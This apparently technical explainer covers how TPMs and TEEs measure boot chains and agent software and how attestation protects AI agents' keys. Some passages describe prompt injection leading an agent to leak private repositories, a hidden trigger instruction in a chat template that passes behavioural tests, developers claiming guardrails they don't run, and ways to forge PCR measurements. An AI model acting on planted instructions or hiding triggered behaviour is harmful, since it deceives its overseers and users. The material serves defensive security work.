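# Trusted Platform Modules and Trusted Execution Environments for AI Agents: Measuring Boot, Measuring Enclaves and Protecting Keys

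## What TPMs and TEEs do for an AI agent

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security processor, or firmware or software acting as one, that stores keys and a record of the software a computer has started, and signs statements about them. A Trusted Execution Environment (TEE) is a region of a processor and its memory that the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) should be unable to read or alter. Most business PCs have a TPM, and many phones and cloud servers have a TEE. Both are starting to be used with AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out by calling tools and online services. They let an agent prove to a service which software it runs and sign in with a key that a thief cannot copy off the machine.

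### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. Changing one bit of the data changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash can serve as a program's fingerprint. In this field, a measurement is a hash of code, data or settings, taken before the computer uses them.

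A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. The signature alone doesn't show who the holder is, so checkers rely on certificates, which are signed statements that a given public key belongs to a given person or device. The signer of a certificate may need a certificate too, and the chain continues up to a root key that the checker already trusts. According to Microsoft's Windows documentation, a TPM's manufacturer can place an "endorsement key" in the TPM and sign a certificate for it, which lets a service tell a real TPM from malware imitating one.

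### Where the two devices came from

The TPM was a response to the malware of the late 1990s. Antivirus programs ran at the same privilege level as the malware they were meant to detect, so malware could switch them off. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) calls this the basic flaw of any software-only defence, since software cannot reliably verify itself. The record of which software had started had to be kept in hardware separate from the computer's main memory. *Trusted Computing* (Ozer, 2003) reported that Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft had formed an alliance to write a specification for such hardware. In *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025), published by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that now publishes the standard, the TPM's designers recall that their work began in that alliance, before the group existed.

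To get the TPM into ordinary PCs, its designers aimed to add no more than a dollar to the cost of a machine. As Osborn and Challener explain, this led to a passive chip that only responds to commands. It does not scan memory or stop programs, and firmware and the operating system compute the measurements it stores. Some TPMs today are separate chips, while others are firmware inside the main processor or software that a cloud host supplies to a virtual machine. These forms differ a good deal in the attacks they withstand.

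TEEs began in mobile phones. The Open Mobile Terminal Platform, an industry group, first defined the term in a standard with two security levels, one against software attacks and a higher one against both software and hardware attacks. Early products used Arm's TrustZone, which divides a processor into a normal and a secure world. Intel's SGX later let a program on a PC or server put part of itself in an enclave, a protected part of a single process. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine from its host, and a virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor used to run large models, extends the protection to its own memory.

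*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares these platforms for use with agents. It finds that an enclave has the narrowest boundary, while a confidential virtual machine can run a complete agent service with little rewriting but has a larger trusted computing base. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

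### Isolating, recording and holding keys

It is easy to speak of "secure hardware" as if it were one thing. An agent can get three separate services from it:

- Isolation keeps other software out of a program's memory while the program runs.
- Recording preserves measurements of what the machine or the TEE loaded, in a form that later software cannot rewrite, and signs them on request.
- Key holding lets software use a private key without being able to read it.

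A TPM records measurements of software and holds keys, but it doesn't isolate anything outside itself. Server TEEs isolate software and record measurements of it. A program inside a TEE can also create a key and keep it in protected memory, but the key is lost when the program stops unless there is a way to seal it, which means encrypting it so that only the same hardware, running approved software, can decrypt it.

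Suppose a coding agent runs on a laptop whose TPM holds the key the agent uses to sign in to a code-hosting site. The laptop boots cleanly, and the TPM holds a record of that boot. An hour later, the developer installs a poisoned software package, and malware starts running under the developer's account.

The malware cannot copy the key, but it may not need to, because it can ask the TPM to sign a login much as the agent does. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a proposed design for agent sign-in, would address this with a separate background program that controls access to the key and refuses any process it did not launch itself. Ganesan concedes that this check is weaker on systems that cannot reliably establish which process started which.

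The boot record doesn't help either. According to Microsoft, Windows stops recording measurements once the operating system has started, so they don't show which applications are in use. If the code-hosting site asks for evidence while the malware is running, a TPM working as designed still returns a valid signature over measurements of a clean start. The malware may also be able to read the agent's conversation and any access tokens in its memory, since nothing isolates the agent from other programs run by the same user.

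### Who gives the evidence and who judges it

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about what software it has loaded. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the standard names for the roles involved. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values, which are the measurements expected from approved software, and against the manufacturer's statement that the hardware is genuine. The relying party is the service that acts on the result, for example by letting an agent publish a package. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party.

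Osborn and Challener describe how the exchange works with a TPM. The server sends the client a nonce, a random number used only once. The TPM hashes its recorded values together with the nonce and signs the result with a key reserved for this purpose. The signed message is called a quote. The server checks the signature and decides whether the values are acceptable. Because the nonce is new each time, an attacker cannot reuse a quote that the machine produced before it was compromised.

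The verdict can reach the relying party by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a verdict, and shows it to each service it uses. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the service, which forwards it to a verifier. The passport model would be more convenient for an agent that calls dozens of services in an hour, but the verdict can become outdated because the software may have changed since the verifier checked it.

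A favourable verdict also doesn't establish that the software is trustworthy. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a software hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit of the code. Otherwise the customer learns that the machine runs version X, but not whether version X is any good. Ozer made much the same complaint in 2003, that the hardware might show whether a device had started securely but not whether the programs on it were trustworthy. Agents add a difficulty, because a measurement can identify the agent runtime (the ordinary program that starts the agent, calls its model and makes its network connections) but cannot show what the model will do after reading a hostile web page.

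### Why agents raise the question

Agents mostly sign in with the developer's existing credentials, such as an SSH key, a GitHub token or a cloud login. Many of these are bearer secrets, which work for anyone who holds them, from any machine. Ganesan argues that this is a bigger problem with agents than with people because agents read untrusted text that can contain instructions, start subprocesses that their own safeguards do not monitor, and act at machine speed with nobody checking each step.

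The best-known figures on agent credentials come from the security company Astrix and cover servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, collected 5,205 code repositories and found that 88% of servers required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue short-lived, limited tokens instead. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% took them from environment variables, which a program normally passes to every subprocess it starts.

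These numbers are rough. Skverer used a language model to analyze each project's README file, not its code, and about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages probably describe some 3,600 servers and not 5,205. In another 26.4% of cases, the model could not classify the server's credentials, which suggests that the true share of static secrets is, if anything, above 53%. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) had earlier found the same pattern by inspection. The official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took long-term credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, which often came from configuration files.

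In February 2026 the security firm Hudson Rock reported that malware had copied the files of a personal AI agent called OpenClaw from a victim's computer. The malware took a token for the agent's gateway, its memory files, and a private key, stored in a plain file, that the software used to sign messages as the victim's device. The malware was not written to target agents. Hudson Rock's Alon Gal told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer sold since 2018, and that it had collected the files by extension and folder name. A TPM could have kept the thief from getting the private key, but it would not have protected the memory files, or the token while it was stored on disk.

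### Four adversaries

Whether the hardware helps depends on who is attacking, because a defence that stops one kind of adversary can be useless against another. Four kinds cover the cases that matter for agents.

An attacker can plant malicious text in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report, without any access to the machine. In a 2025 incident that Ganesan recounts, a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. Attestation would not have detected the attack, because the approved agent was running and using its own credentials at the proper site. Hardware can prevent the attacker from stealing a key, but only narrower permissions or human approval would limit the agent's misuse of the access it has.

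Other code on the machine runs with the same privileges as the agent, like the malware in the laptop example. On November 17, 2026, attackers published two poisoned versions of Microsoft's own framework for building agents, 33 minutes apart. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports that the installed packages ran a credential stealer every time Python started, even if no program used the framework. The stealer copied environment variables and credential files. It also requested new access tokens from Microsoft's cloud, so replacing the stored secrets afterwards was not enough. Malware like this can't copy a hardware-bound key, which the hardware will use on request but never reveal, but it can still make requests that use the key.

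An administrator, a cloud operator, or an intruder who has gained the same powers controls the operating system or the hypervisor. Forough and colleagues point out that a cloud provider with access to the hypervisor can read a model's weights and the user's conversation in plaintext, whatever protections the application has. TEEs are meant to protect against this kind of adversary. Ganesan's design does not try to protect against administrators of developer machines.

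Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos seeded about two million prompts with unique links and credentials and watched for anyone using them. It found that attackers had been inside three AI hosting firms for months without the firms' knowledge, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). In the largest breach, the thief tried some of the planted cloud keys within hours. Some hosts on an AI marketplace also collected what customers sent, by offering the lowest prices and switching on logging.

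A TEE around the model might not have been enough in the largest breach. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, which indicates that the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived. For a TEE to help there, the customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the protected memory rather than at a server in front of it.

Finally, an adversary may have physical access to the hardware. This person may attach probes to a TPM's wiring or put an interposer, a small circuit that observes or interferes with memory traffic, between a memory module and its socket. Birkholz and colleagues note that for this reason a verifier may trust a device on its own premises but not one that somebody else owns. The operator of a rented server is often this adversary too, since its technicians can open the machine. If a TEE protects against the hypervisor but not against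 an interposer, the customer still has to rely on the operator's staff and the data centre's physical security.

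## Recording the boot in a TPM

By the time a coding agent starts on a laptop, the machine has already run its firmware, one or more boot loaders and the operating system kernel. Any of these could have tampered with what ran after it. In a measured boot, each stage records a measurement of the next one before running it. The measurements go into the TPM's Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), of which a typical TPM has 24. Software can change a PCR only by extending it with a new measurement or, under fixed rules, resetting it, so it cannot set the register to a value of its choice.

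### The first code

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) requires each boot stage to measure the next one before handing over control. The first code to run can't be measured this way because nothing runs before it. The specification treats that code as trusted and calls it the static root of trust for measurement.

The TPM can't detect that the first code to run has been replaced, because it only stores the hashes it receives. If attackers replaced that code, their version could load tampered firmware while sending the TPM the hash of the genuine firmware, and the tampered firmware could do the same for the boot loader. Every register would then hold the expected value. The first code may also record its own version or hash, but a replacement could send the genuine values.

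Manufacturers therefore have to protect this code by other means, and the specification requires that only they be able to change it. It also requires the TPM and the processor to reset together, so that the boot registers return to their starting values only when the first code is about to run again. Malware that could reset the TPM alone could erase the record of itself and extend the registers with the measurements of a clean boot. If the first code fails to start the TPM, it has to block access to the TPM or stop the boot, because a later program could otherwise start the TPM and record a false history.

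Many Intel machines move the starting point into the processor with a feature called Boot Guard. The processor checks the firmware's signature before running it and measures the firmware in the process. The security blogger mjg59 (2023) explains in *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* why ordinary firmware cannot fake this measurement. A TPM accepts commands at several privilege levels, called localities, and only the processor can reach the one Boot Guard uses. Measuring from that level gives PCR 0 a different starting value, which affects every value that follows. The verifier must still trust Intel's processor and signed startup code, but these are harder to alter than a flash chip on the motherboard.

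### Extending a register

To measure a boot loader, the firmware hashes the file and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM then replaces the register's value:

**new PCR = H(old PCR ‖ H(event))**

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ joins two values end to end, and the event is whatever the stage measures, such as a program or a setting. Most PCRs start at zero. A TPM is usually a slow chip on a slow connection, so firmware does most of the hashing on the main processor and sends the TPM only the result.

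Order matters because each value goes into the calculation of the next. If a and b are the hashes of two programs, extending a and then b gives H(H(0 ‖ a) ‖ b), while the reverse order gives a different value, H(H(0 ‖ b) ‖ a).

Software can't remove an entry either. It would need to add an event that changes the register's current value to the one it would hold without that entry, and nobody knows a practical way to find such an event for SHA-256. A malicious boot loader can add any number of entries, but it can't remove its own hash, which the previous stage recorded before the boot loader ran.

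### From power-on to Linux

strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, a page from an open-source VPN project, prints the record of a real Intel machine starting Ubuntu. It holds 136 measurements, which fall into these stages:

1. The processor, using Boot Guard, measures the first firmware code into PCR 0.
2. The firmware measures its version, the rest of its own code and some hardware description tables into PCR 0. It puts settings and the boot order into PCR 1, and nine drivers into PCR 2.
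3. The firmware measures its secure boot settings into PCR 7. These include whether secure boot is on and which signing keys and programs it accepts or bans.
4. Just before it tries to start an operating system, the firmware extends PCRs 0 to 6 with a separator, a fixed value that marks where the firmware's preparations end. PCR 7 received its separator earlier, straight after the secure boot settings.
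5. The firmware measures the disk's partition table into PCR 5 and the first boot loader into PCR 4. On Ubuntu this loader is shim, a small signed program that lets Linux distributions use their own signing keys. The firmware also records in PCR 7 the certificate that it used to approve shim.
6. Shim measures the main boot loader, GRUB, into PCR 4 and the certificate that approved it into PCR 7. It puts its own lists of accepted and banned keys into PCR 14.
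7. GRUB measures every command it executes into PCR 8 and every file it reads into PCR 9. The last of these are the Linux kernel, the kernel's command line (its startup options) and the initrd, a small temporary file system that Linux uses while starting. The kernel also goes into PCR 4.

GRUB accounts for 78 of the 136 entries because it records each configuration line it executes. PCRs 3 and 6 received only the separator, so they end with the same value. Once the kernel is running, Linux, rather than the firmware, is responsible for measuring the programs that start later, including the agent.

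Some newer Linux systems boot without GRUB, using a unified kernel image, a single file that contains the kernel, the initrd and the command line. A small program at the front of the file, systemd-stub, measures each part into PCR 11 before it starts the kernel. It measures options and credentials from outside the file into PCR 12. According to the documentation of systemd, the software that manages startup on most Linux systems, later services extend PCR 11 with words such as "enter-initrd", "leave-initrd" and "ready" as the boot reaches each point. On strongSwan's machine, which used GRUB, PCRs 11 and 12 stayed at zero.

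UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists which component uses which register on Linux. These are the ones that matter most for judging a boot:

| PCR | What goes in | Who measures it | What changes the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The manufacturer's firmware code and version | Processor or first code, then firmware | A firmware update |
| 2 | Drivers and firmware programs from add-in cards | Firmware | Adding, removing or updating a card, and sometimes moving it to another slot |
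| 4 | Boot loaders, boot attempts, and the kernel if it starts as a UEFI program | Firmware, then shim | A boot loader or kernel update, a failed boot attempt, or opening the boot menu |
| 7 | Secure boot settings and the certificates that approved each program | Firmware, then shim | Switching secure boot on or off, new keys or bans, or a loader signed with another key |
| 8 and 9 | GRUB's commands and the kernel command line (8); files GRUB reads (9) | GRUB | Editing GRUB's configuration, choosing another menu entry, or updating the kernel or initrd |
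| 11 | The parts of a unified kernel image, then boot-phase words | systemd-stub, then systemd | A new kernel image, or reaching the next phase of the boot |
| 12 | Command lines, credentials and add-ons from outside the image | systemd-boot and systemd-stub | Changing any of these |

UEFI in the table is the standard interface between a modern PC's firmware and its operating system.

Not every machine follows this layout. TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* shows that coreboot, an alternative firmware, measures its own code into PCR 2. Windows assigns its own purposes to PCRs 11 to 14. To interpret a register's value, a verifier has to know which firmware and operating system the machine uses.

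### The event log and its replay

A PCR's final value is a single hash that doesn't reveal which events produced it, so the machine also keeps an event log, an ordered list of what each stage measured. The log sits unprotected in ordinary memory, where malware with enough privilege can edit it. To check the log, the verifier replays it by repeating the extend calculation on the logged digests, then compares the result with the register value in the TPM's signed quote.

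Take a simplified PCR 4 with three events. S, G and K stand for the digests of shim, GRUB and the kernel.

| Event | Digest in the log | Register value afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Power-on | none | P₀ = all zeros |
| 1. Shim | S | P₁ = H(P₀ ‖ S) |
| 2. GRUB | G | P₂ = H(P₁ ‖ G) |
| 3. Kernel | K | P₃ = H(P₂ ‖ K) |

The TPM signs P₃. The verifier starts from zeros, hashes in each digest from the log in order, and also gets P₃, so it can rely on all three digests. It then compares each digest with its reference values.

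Now suppose an attacker has replaced GRUB with a tampered copy whose digest is X. Shim measures the copy before running it, so the register goes from P₁ to Q₂ = H(P₁ ‖ X) and then to Q₃ = H(Q₂ ‖ K). The attacker has two choices:

- Send the old log, with G in the second row. The verifier's calculation departs from the register's real history at event 2, and the genuine kernel digest in the third row doesn't bring them back together. The verifier arrives at P₃, but the TPM has signed Q₃.
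- Send the true log, with X in the second row. The replay succeeds, but X isn't on the verifier's list of approved boot loaders.

If the final value computed from the event log differs from the value in the TPM's register, the verifier can't tell which log entry is false, so it has to distrust every event logged for that register.

Replay protects the digests in the log but not always the descriptions beside them. For example, when GRUB reads a file, the log entry gives the file's name, but the digest covers only its contents. An attacker could change the name in the log and the replay would still succeed. A careful verifier identifies programs by their digests and treats the descriptions as hints.

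The verifier should also read the whole log. The Trusted Computing Group warns against ignoring boot attempts that appear to have failed, because a malicious loader can add entries that make it look as though it never ran and a clean loader followed. The malicious loader's own digest still appears earlier in the log, in an entry for PCR 4.

### Values that can be calculated in advance

The UAPI Group distinguishes two uses for these registers. In the first, a verifier replays the log afterwards to find out what happened. In the second, someone decides beforehand which value is acceptable, for instance so that the TPM will release a disk key only when the register holds that value. The second use requires knowing the value before the machine boots.

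PCR 4 is poorly suited to that. It covers the kernel, shim, any other loader, and the firmware's record of the boot options it tried. Two laptops with the same kernel will have different PCR 4 values if one has a newer shim or first tried to boot from a USB stick.

PCR 11 covers only the fixed contents of a unified kernel image, in a fixed order, so the people who build the image can run the extend calculation, add the boot-phase words, and publish the expected value for each phase with the image. Each value will be the same on every machine that boots the image, whatever firmware the machine has.

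An attacker can also boot another system that leaves PCR 11 at zero, then extend the register with the published digests to produce the approved value without running the approved kernel. But the firmware will have measured the attacker's loader into PCR 4, and the loader's certificate, or the fact that secure boot was off, into PCR 7. PCR 11 is therefore good evidence of which kernel started only when checked together with PCR 4 or PCR 7.

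### Measured boot and secure boot

People often confuse measured boot with secure boot, which covers the same chain of programs. In secure boot, the firmware checks each program's signature and refuses to run any not signed by an accepted key. This doesn't require a TPM. Measured boot records the programs but doesn't block them. A machine with a tampered boot loader will start normally, and the tampering will matter only if a verifier later examines the record or the TPM withholds a key because the recorded values are wrong.

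Measured boot records the secure boot settings in PCR 7, which lets a remote service learn whether secure boot was on and whose keys the machine accepted. PCR 7 reveals less about which programs ran. The firmware records each approving certificate only once, so different programs signed under the same certificate can produce the same PCR 7 value. An old boot loader with a known flaw can therefore look much like its repaired version in PCR 7, unless the ban list already includes the old one. PCR 4 would show the difference, but its value changes with every update to those programs.

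### Restarting the measurement after boot

A verifier that relies on the chain described so far has to trust the firmware, every driver on every card and each boot loader. A flaw in any of them can make the record unreliable from that point on. Late launch, formally called dynamic root of trust for measurement, can remove the need to trust most of them. Intel's version is Trusted Execution Technology (TXT).

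With TXT, software that is already running executes a special processor instruction. The processor halts its other cores, resets PCRs 17 to 22 and measures a module signed by Intel. The module checks the machine's configuration, then measures and starts the new kernel or hypervisor. The verifier can then judge the new software by PCRs 17 and 18, whatever ran before it.

Ordinary software can't imitate a late launch because the PCRs start from different values. PCRs 17 to 22 hold all ones after a normal boot, as they did on strongSwan's machine, and only a late launch sets them to zero. Software that extended them from all ones couldn't reproduce the values from a late launch. The Trusted Computing Group stresses that the normal boot and late launch chains share only the TPM, so a verifier may still want to check both if firmware settings matter.

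Linux has long needed a separate program, tboot, to use TXT. *Secure Launch Overview* (Smith, 2026) describes a project to let the kernel start a late launch itself on Intel, AMD and Arm hardware. Philipson (2026) posted the sixteenth version of the project's patches in May. This version supports only Intel, with AMD support to follow.

Late launch still leaves some of the old firmware in the trusted computing base. In the discussion of an earlier version, the kernel developer Biesheuvel (2026) pointed out that Linux still calls some of the firmware's code after the launch, for instance to change boot settings. That code runs with the kernel's full privileges, but the new chain has not measured it, so an exploit hidden there could undo the benefit of late launch. Smith agreed and said he had argued early on for being able to measure that code too.

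### When the record goes wrong

If a boot loader doesn't measure what it loads, the chain of measurements stops there. PCR 4 shows that the loader ran, but the log has no entry for the kernel, and the registers meant for the operating system may stay at zero. A verifier can detect this if it requires an entry for every stage instead of checking only the entries it receives.

A gap in the measurements is much more dangerous if an attacker can fill it with false ones. A TPM may keep several sets of PCRs, called banks, each using a different hash function. Google's *CVE-2021-42299* describes how the firmware of Microsoft's Surface Pro 3 laptop extended only the SHA-1 bank, even when the SHA-256 bank was also active. An attacker could boot an unmeasured system and extend the untouched SHA-256 registers with the measurements of a healthy machine. The healthy machine's log would then replay correctly,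 because the registers had received the digests it listed. To detect the attack, a verifier would need to know about the faulty firmware or request the SHA-1 bank as well.

The open-source firmware Dasharo had a milder form of the problem. Until 2026, its coreboot component could fill only one bank. The log format requires a digest for every active bank, so the firmware wrote dummy values for the others, and a tool that doesn't skip them gets the wrong result.

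**The firmware omits the separator.** Without this marker, later software can keep extending the firmware's registers, and a verifier can't reliably tell which measurements came from the firmware. The omission is easy to spot in a register that receives nothing else. PCR 6 on strongSwan's machine, for example, would have been zero. McDowell (2024) wrote a check for a firmware test suite that looks for separators in PCRs 0 to 7. systemd extends those registers with the word "os-separator" as soon as Linux services can reach the TPM, which marks a boundary even if the firmware did not.

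A misplaced separator can also prevent BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, from relying on secure boot. In the forum post *TPM PCR7 binding fails due to firmware breaking TCG spec*, holmes0 reported that a PC's firmware had logged a certificate both before and after the PCR 7 separator, and that BitLocker had marked the separator entry "missing or invalid".

If the firmware can't take a measurement, it records a different separator value. A verifier that counts separators without checking their values would accept a boot that the firmware had marked as faulty.

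**An update changes the expected values.** This is by far the most common case. A firmware update changes PCR 0, and a new list of banned boot loaders changes PCR 7. According to Dasharo's documentation, disabling one device can change the log entries for the setting itself, the device's driver and the list of boot options. Even the first boot after installing Dasharo differs from the second, because the firmware is still setting up its secure boot variables. GRUB measures a small file in which it also records failed boots, so a crash during startup can change PCR 9 without an update.

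A verifier that compares whole registers with fixed values will reject all these machines. Intel's *tpm log*, documentation for its attestation service, recommends replaying the log and then testing the individual events that matter, such as whether secure boot was on. This tolerates harmless changes, but someone has to decide which changes are harmless.

A PCR value can also look right when the code has changed. Some add-in cards allow firmware updates while the operating system is running, and PCR 2 then keeps the old measurement until the next boot.

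Sometimes the values recomputed from the boot log do not match those in the TPM's registers. fwupd is a Linux tool for updating firmware, and its *TPM PCR0 differs from reconstruction* lists four possible explanations: an error in the log, an error in the tool, a hardware failure, or malware. Several documented cases turned out to be errors in the log or the tool.

In the case that mjg59 investigated, replaying the event log did not reproduce the value in PCR 7. Boot Guard takes its measurements before any firmware runs, when no log exists yet, so the firmware has to recalculate them later and write the log entries. This firmware had got one of them wrong. mjg59 found the correct digest by attaching a logic analyser to the wires between the processor and the TPM. The replay succeeded once that digest was in the log. Until then, nobody could have used the log to establish whether secure boot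 had been on.

The log can also lack events that the firmware measured after Linux copied it, as described in a bug report on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker. The Trusted Computing Group's specification provides a second table for these late events, but this table helps a verifier only if the operating system adds the events to the log.

Bussy (2026), in *PCR 0 extended without a corresponding TCG event-log entry on Meteor Lake*, reported a laptop running coreboot whose log contained no measurement for PCR 0, although the register wasn't zero. A Linux tool that predicts register values stopped with the message "Event log for PCR 0 does not match PCR state, refusing." Bussy suspected that Intel's startup code had made an unlogged measurement. Almost certainly, something had extended PCR 0 with a separator and failed to log it, which is a simpler explanation. The value in Bussy's PCR 0 is identical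 to the one in PCRs 3 and 6 on strongSwan's machine, where those registers had received only a separator.

Although the cause is harmless, PCR 0 on that laptop contains no firmware measurements, because they are all in PCR 2. A verifier that followed the standard layout and approved the laptop's PCR 0 value would also accept any other firmware that sends only a separator to PCR 0.

If a service makes exceptions for machines whose logs don't replay because of such bugs, it should tie each exception to a known fault in a particular firmware version, as mjg59's team planned to do with a hard-coded correction. Otherwise, an attacker who knew about the exceptions could get through by sending a broken log.

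## Measuring the agent's software at launch

The boot record covers what the machine loads up to and including the kernel. To identify the running agent, a service also needs measurements of the programs that Linux starts later and of things that aren't programs, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Linux has standard tools for measuring programs, but whoever deploys the agent has to arrange the other measurements.

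### Linux IMA and PCR 10

The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files just before programs run or read them. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, part of the IMA documentation, explains that IMA appends each hash to its own event log and extends it into PCR 10. The log's first entry is a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which ties the log to the preceding boot. A verifier can replay this log against a quote of PCR 10, as it does with the firmware's log.

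IMA measures only the files its policy selects. An administrator writes the policy as a list of rules, in the format given in the Linux kernel's *ima policy* page. The default policy on the Linux-IMA Wiki mainly covers executables and the libraries that programs load. This suits compiled programs better than the many agents written in Python, whose code the interpreter reads as ordinary text. If such an agent runs under an ordinary user account, IMA can record the interpreter but miss the agent's code and any poisoned package the agent imports.

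The administrator can add a rule to measure files that programs read without executing, but this makes the log much longer and requires many more reference values. *PDRIMA* (2025) lists research extensions of IMA that measure such text files or split the log by container, and notes that they all still depend on an uncompromised kernel.

Even the standard log is hard to check in practice. The open-source project Keylime collects IMA logs and TPM quotes from many machines and warns when a machine no longer looks trustworthy. According to *PRA-TLS* (2026), an earlier experiment with Keylime and IMA found that unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail the check, and that attackers could evade detection in five ways.

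### systemd's entries and extra registers

systemd's boot-phase words in PCR 11 continue after startup, with "shutdown" and "final" as the machine stops. They let the TPM release a secret in one phase only. For example, it can release the disk key while the initrd is running and refuse it afterwards, when agents and malware could ask for it. systemd also measures the machine's ID and its file systems into PCR 15.

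That leaves almost nowhere to record an agent's measurements. In *Measured Boot, Secure Attestation & co, with systemd*, Poettering (2024) complained that TPMs have too few PCRs and that all the available ones already had assigned uses. systemd therefore makes extra registers, called NvPCRs, from small slots in the TPM's own storage. Software can extend an NvPCR much like a real PCR.

The NvPCR named "verity" is the most useful one for agents. The kernel feature dm-verity checks every block of a disk image against a single root hash. Before systemd activates an image protected this way, it records the root hash and the keys that signed it in this NvPCR. One entry can therefore identify every file of an agent shipped as such an image. An administrator can also define a new NvPCR in a short file and extend it from the command line, so a launch script could record a hash of the system prompt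 there.

Anyone with access to the TPM can delete one of these slots and recreate it empty, which lets malware replace the record. An earlier version of systemd guarded against this with a secret value, but any privileged process that could read the secret could recreate the register with its own contents. systemd now allows only the initrd to make the first entry, and it records each register's access rules in PCR 9, so a verifier can detect a replacement with looser rules.

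### What to hash

An agent has more parts than an ordinary program, and some are harder to measure than others:

| Part | Can the launcher hash it? | Cost | What a verifier misses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Yes, including its scripts | Little time, but a new reference value for each release | A modified runtime that skips approval prompts or copies credentials |
| Container image (the packaged files the runtime needs) | Yes, with one hash for the whole image | A new reference value for each rebuild | A poisoned library under an approved runtime |
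| Model weights | Yes, if they are on the machine | Seconds or minutes of reading | A substituted or retrained model |
| System prompt | Yes, the fixed part | Almost no time, but any rewording changes the hash | An added instruction |
| Tool list | Yes, if it stays fixed for the session | The agent can't pick up new tools while running | An extra tool, or a changed description of an old one |
| Policy file | Yes | Almost no time | Loosened permissions |
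| Memory | Yes, but there is no approved value to compare it with | A new hash after every write | Instructions planted in an earlier session |

The model's weights take the longest to measure. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that runs several agents inside one confidential virtual machine. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega can reuse most of this work, but attesting each request's input and output adds about 200 milliseconds. Outside a TEE, IMA in the Linux kernel can record a digest from fs-verity, which hashes a read-only file in advance and checks each block as a program reads it. IMA then doesn't have to reread many gigabytes of weights at each launch.

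A list of components to hash can easily omit settings that affect an agent's output. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, hashed six parts of an agent, including the model, prompt and tools, but left out the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the chat template, which formats messages for the model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, raising the temperature changed 33% of the outputs and adding an instruction through the template changed 78%, but all the hashes still matched.

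Another test used a template with a hidden instruction that took effect only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. The agent made the same decisions as the original on every ordinary test task, but 86% of its answers to 58 trigger prompts were harmful. Neither the hashes nor the behavioural tests caught the hidden instruction. Hashes can also raise false alarms. A paraphrase of the system prompt failed the check even though it changed none of the agent's decisions.

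*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) suggests registering a fixed set of tools when the agent starts and including it in the measurement. The measurement would then show a verifier that the agent had no other tools in that session, but not whether two approved tools, such as one that reads files and one that sends email, could together leak data. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the local hash covers its description but not its code.

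The program that computes the hashes also has to be measured. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares an agent's model, tools and prompt with approved versions before the model runs, but it does this inside a single simulated process and doesn't measure the program or its host. On a real machine, the program could report false hashes, just as replaced firmware could at boot, so the kernel or the TEE has to measure it first. The program then has to record its results before the agent starts.

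Memory needs a different kind of protection because it is supposed to change. Omega encrypts each saved entry and numbers it with a counter that only goes up, so it can detect when a cloud host edits the memory or restores an old copy. It can't detect a false statement that the agent itself saved from a hostile web page.

### When the model runs elsewhere

Many agents call a model over the network. The local measurements can then cover the program that makes the call, the address it uses and the certificate it accepts, but not the model itself. The provider could switch to a cheaper model or add hidden instructions without changing any local hash.

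*AEX* (2026) proposes that the API return a signed statement linking each request to its output. The statement can expose an intermediary that rewrites requests, but it doesn't prove which weights produced the output or rule out a hidden prompt. A dishonest signer can also sign a false statement.

The provider can give better evidence by running the model in a TEE and attesting it separately. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that does this and publishes the approved versions of the model, runtime and system prompt. The agent, or a verifier acting for it, must also check this evidence and make sure that the agent's connection ends inside that TEE.

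### Proof-of-Guardrail

It can be useful to attest only one part of an agent. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, consider a developer who advertises a guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's messages and tool calls, but doesn't run it. Users can't inspect the agent because its prompts are trade secrets. Proof-of-Guardrail lets the developer prove that the guardrail ran without revealing them:

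1. The TEE loads and measures an open-source wrapper program that contains the guardrail.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover, and applies the guardrail to what goes in and out.
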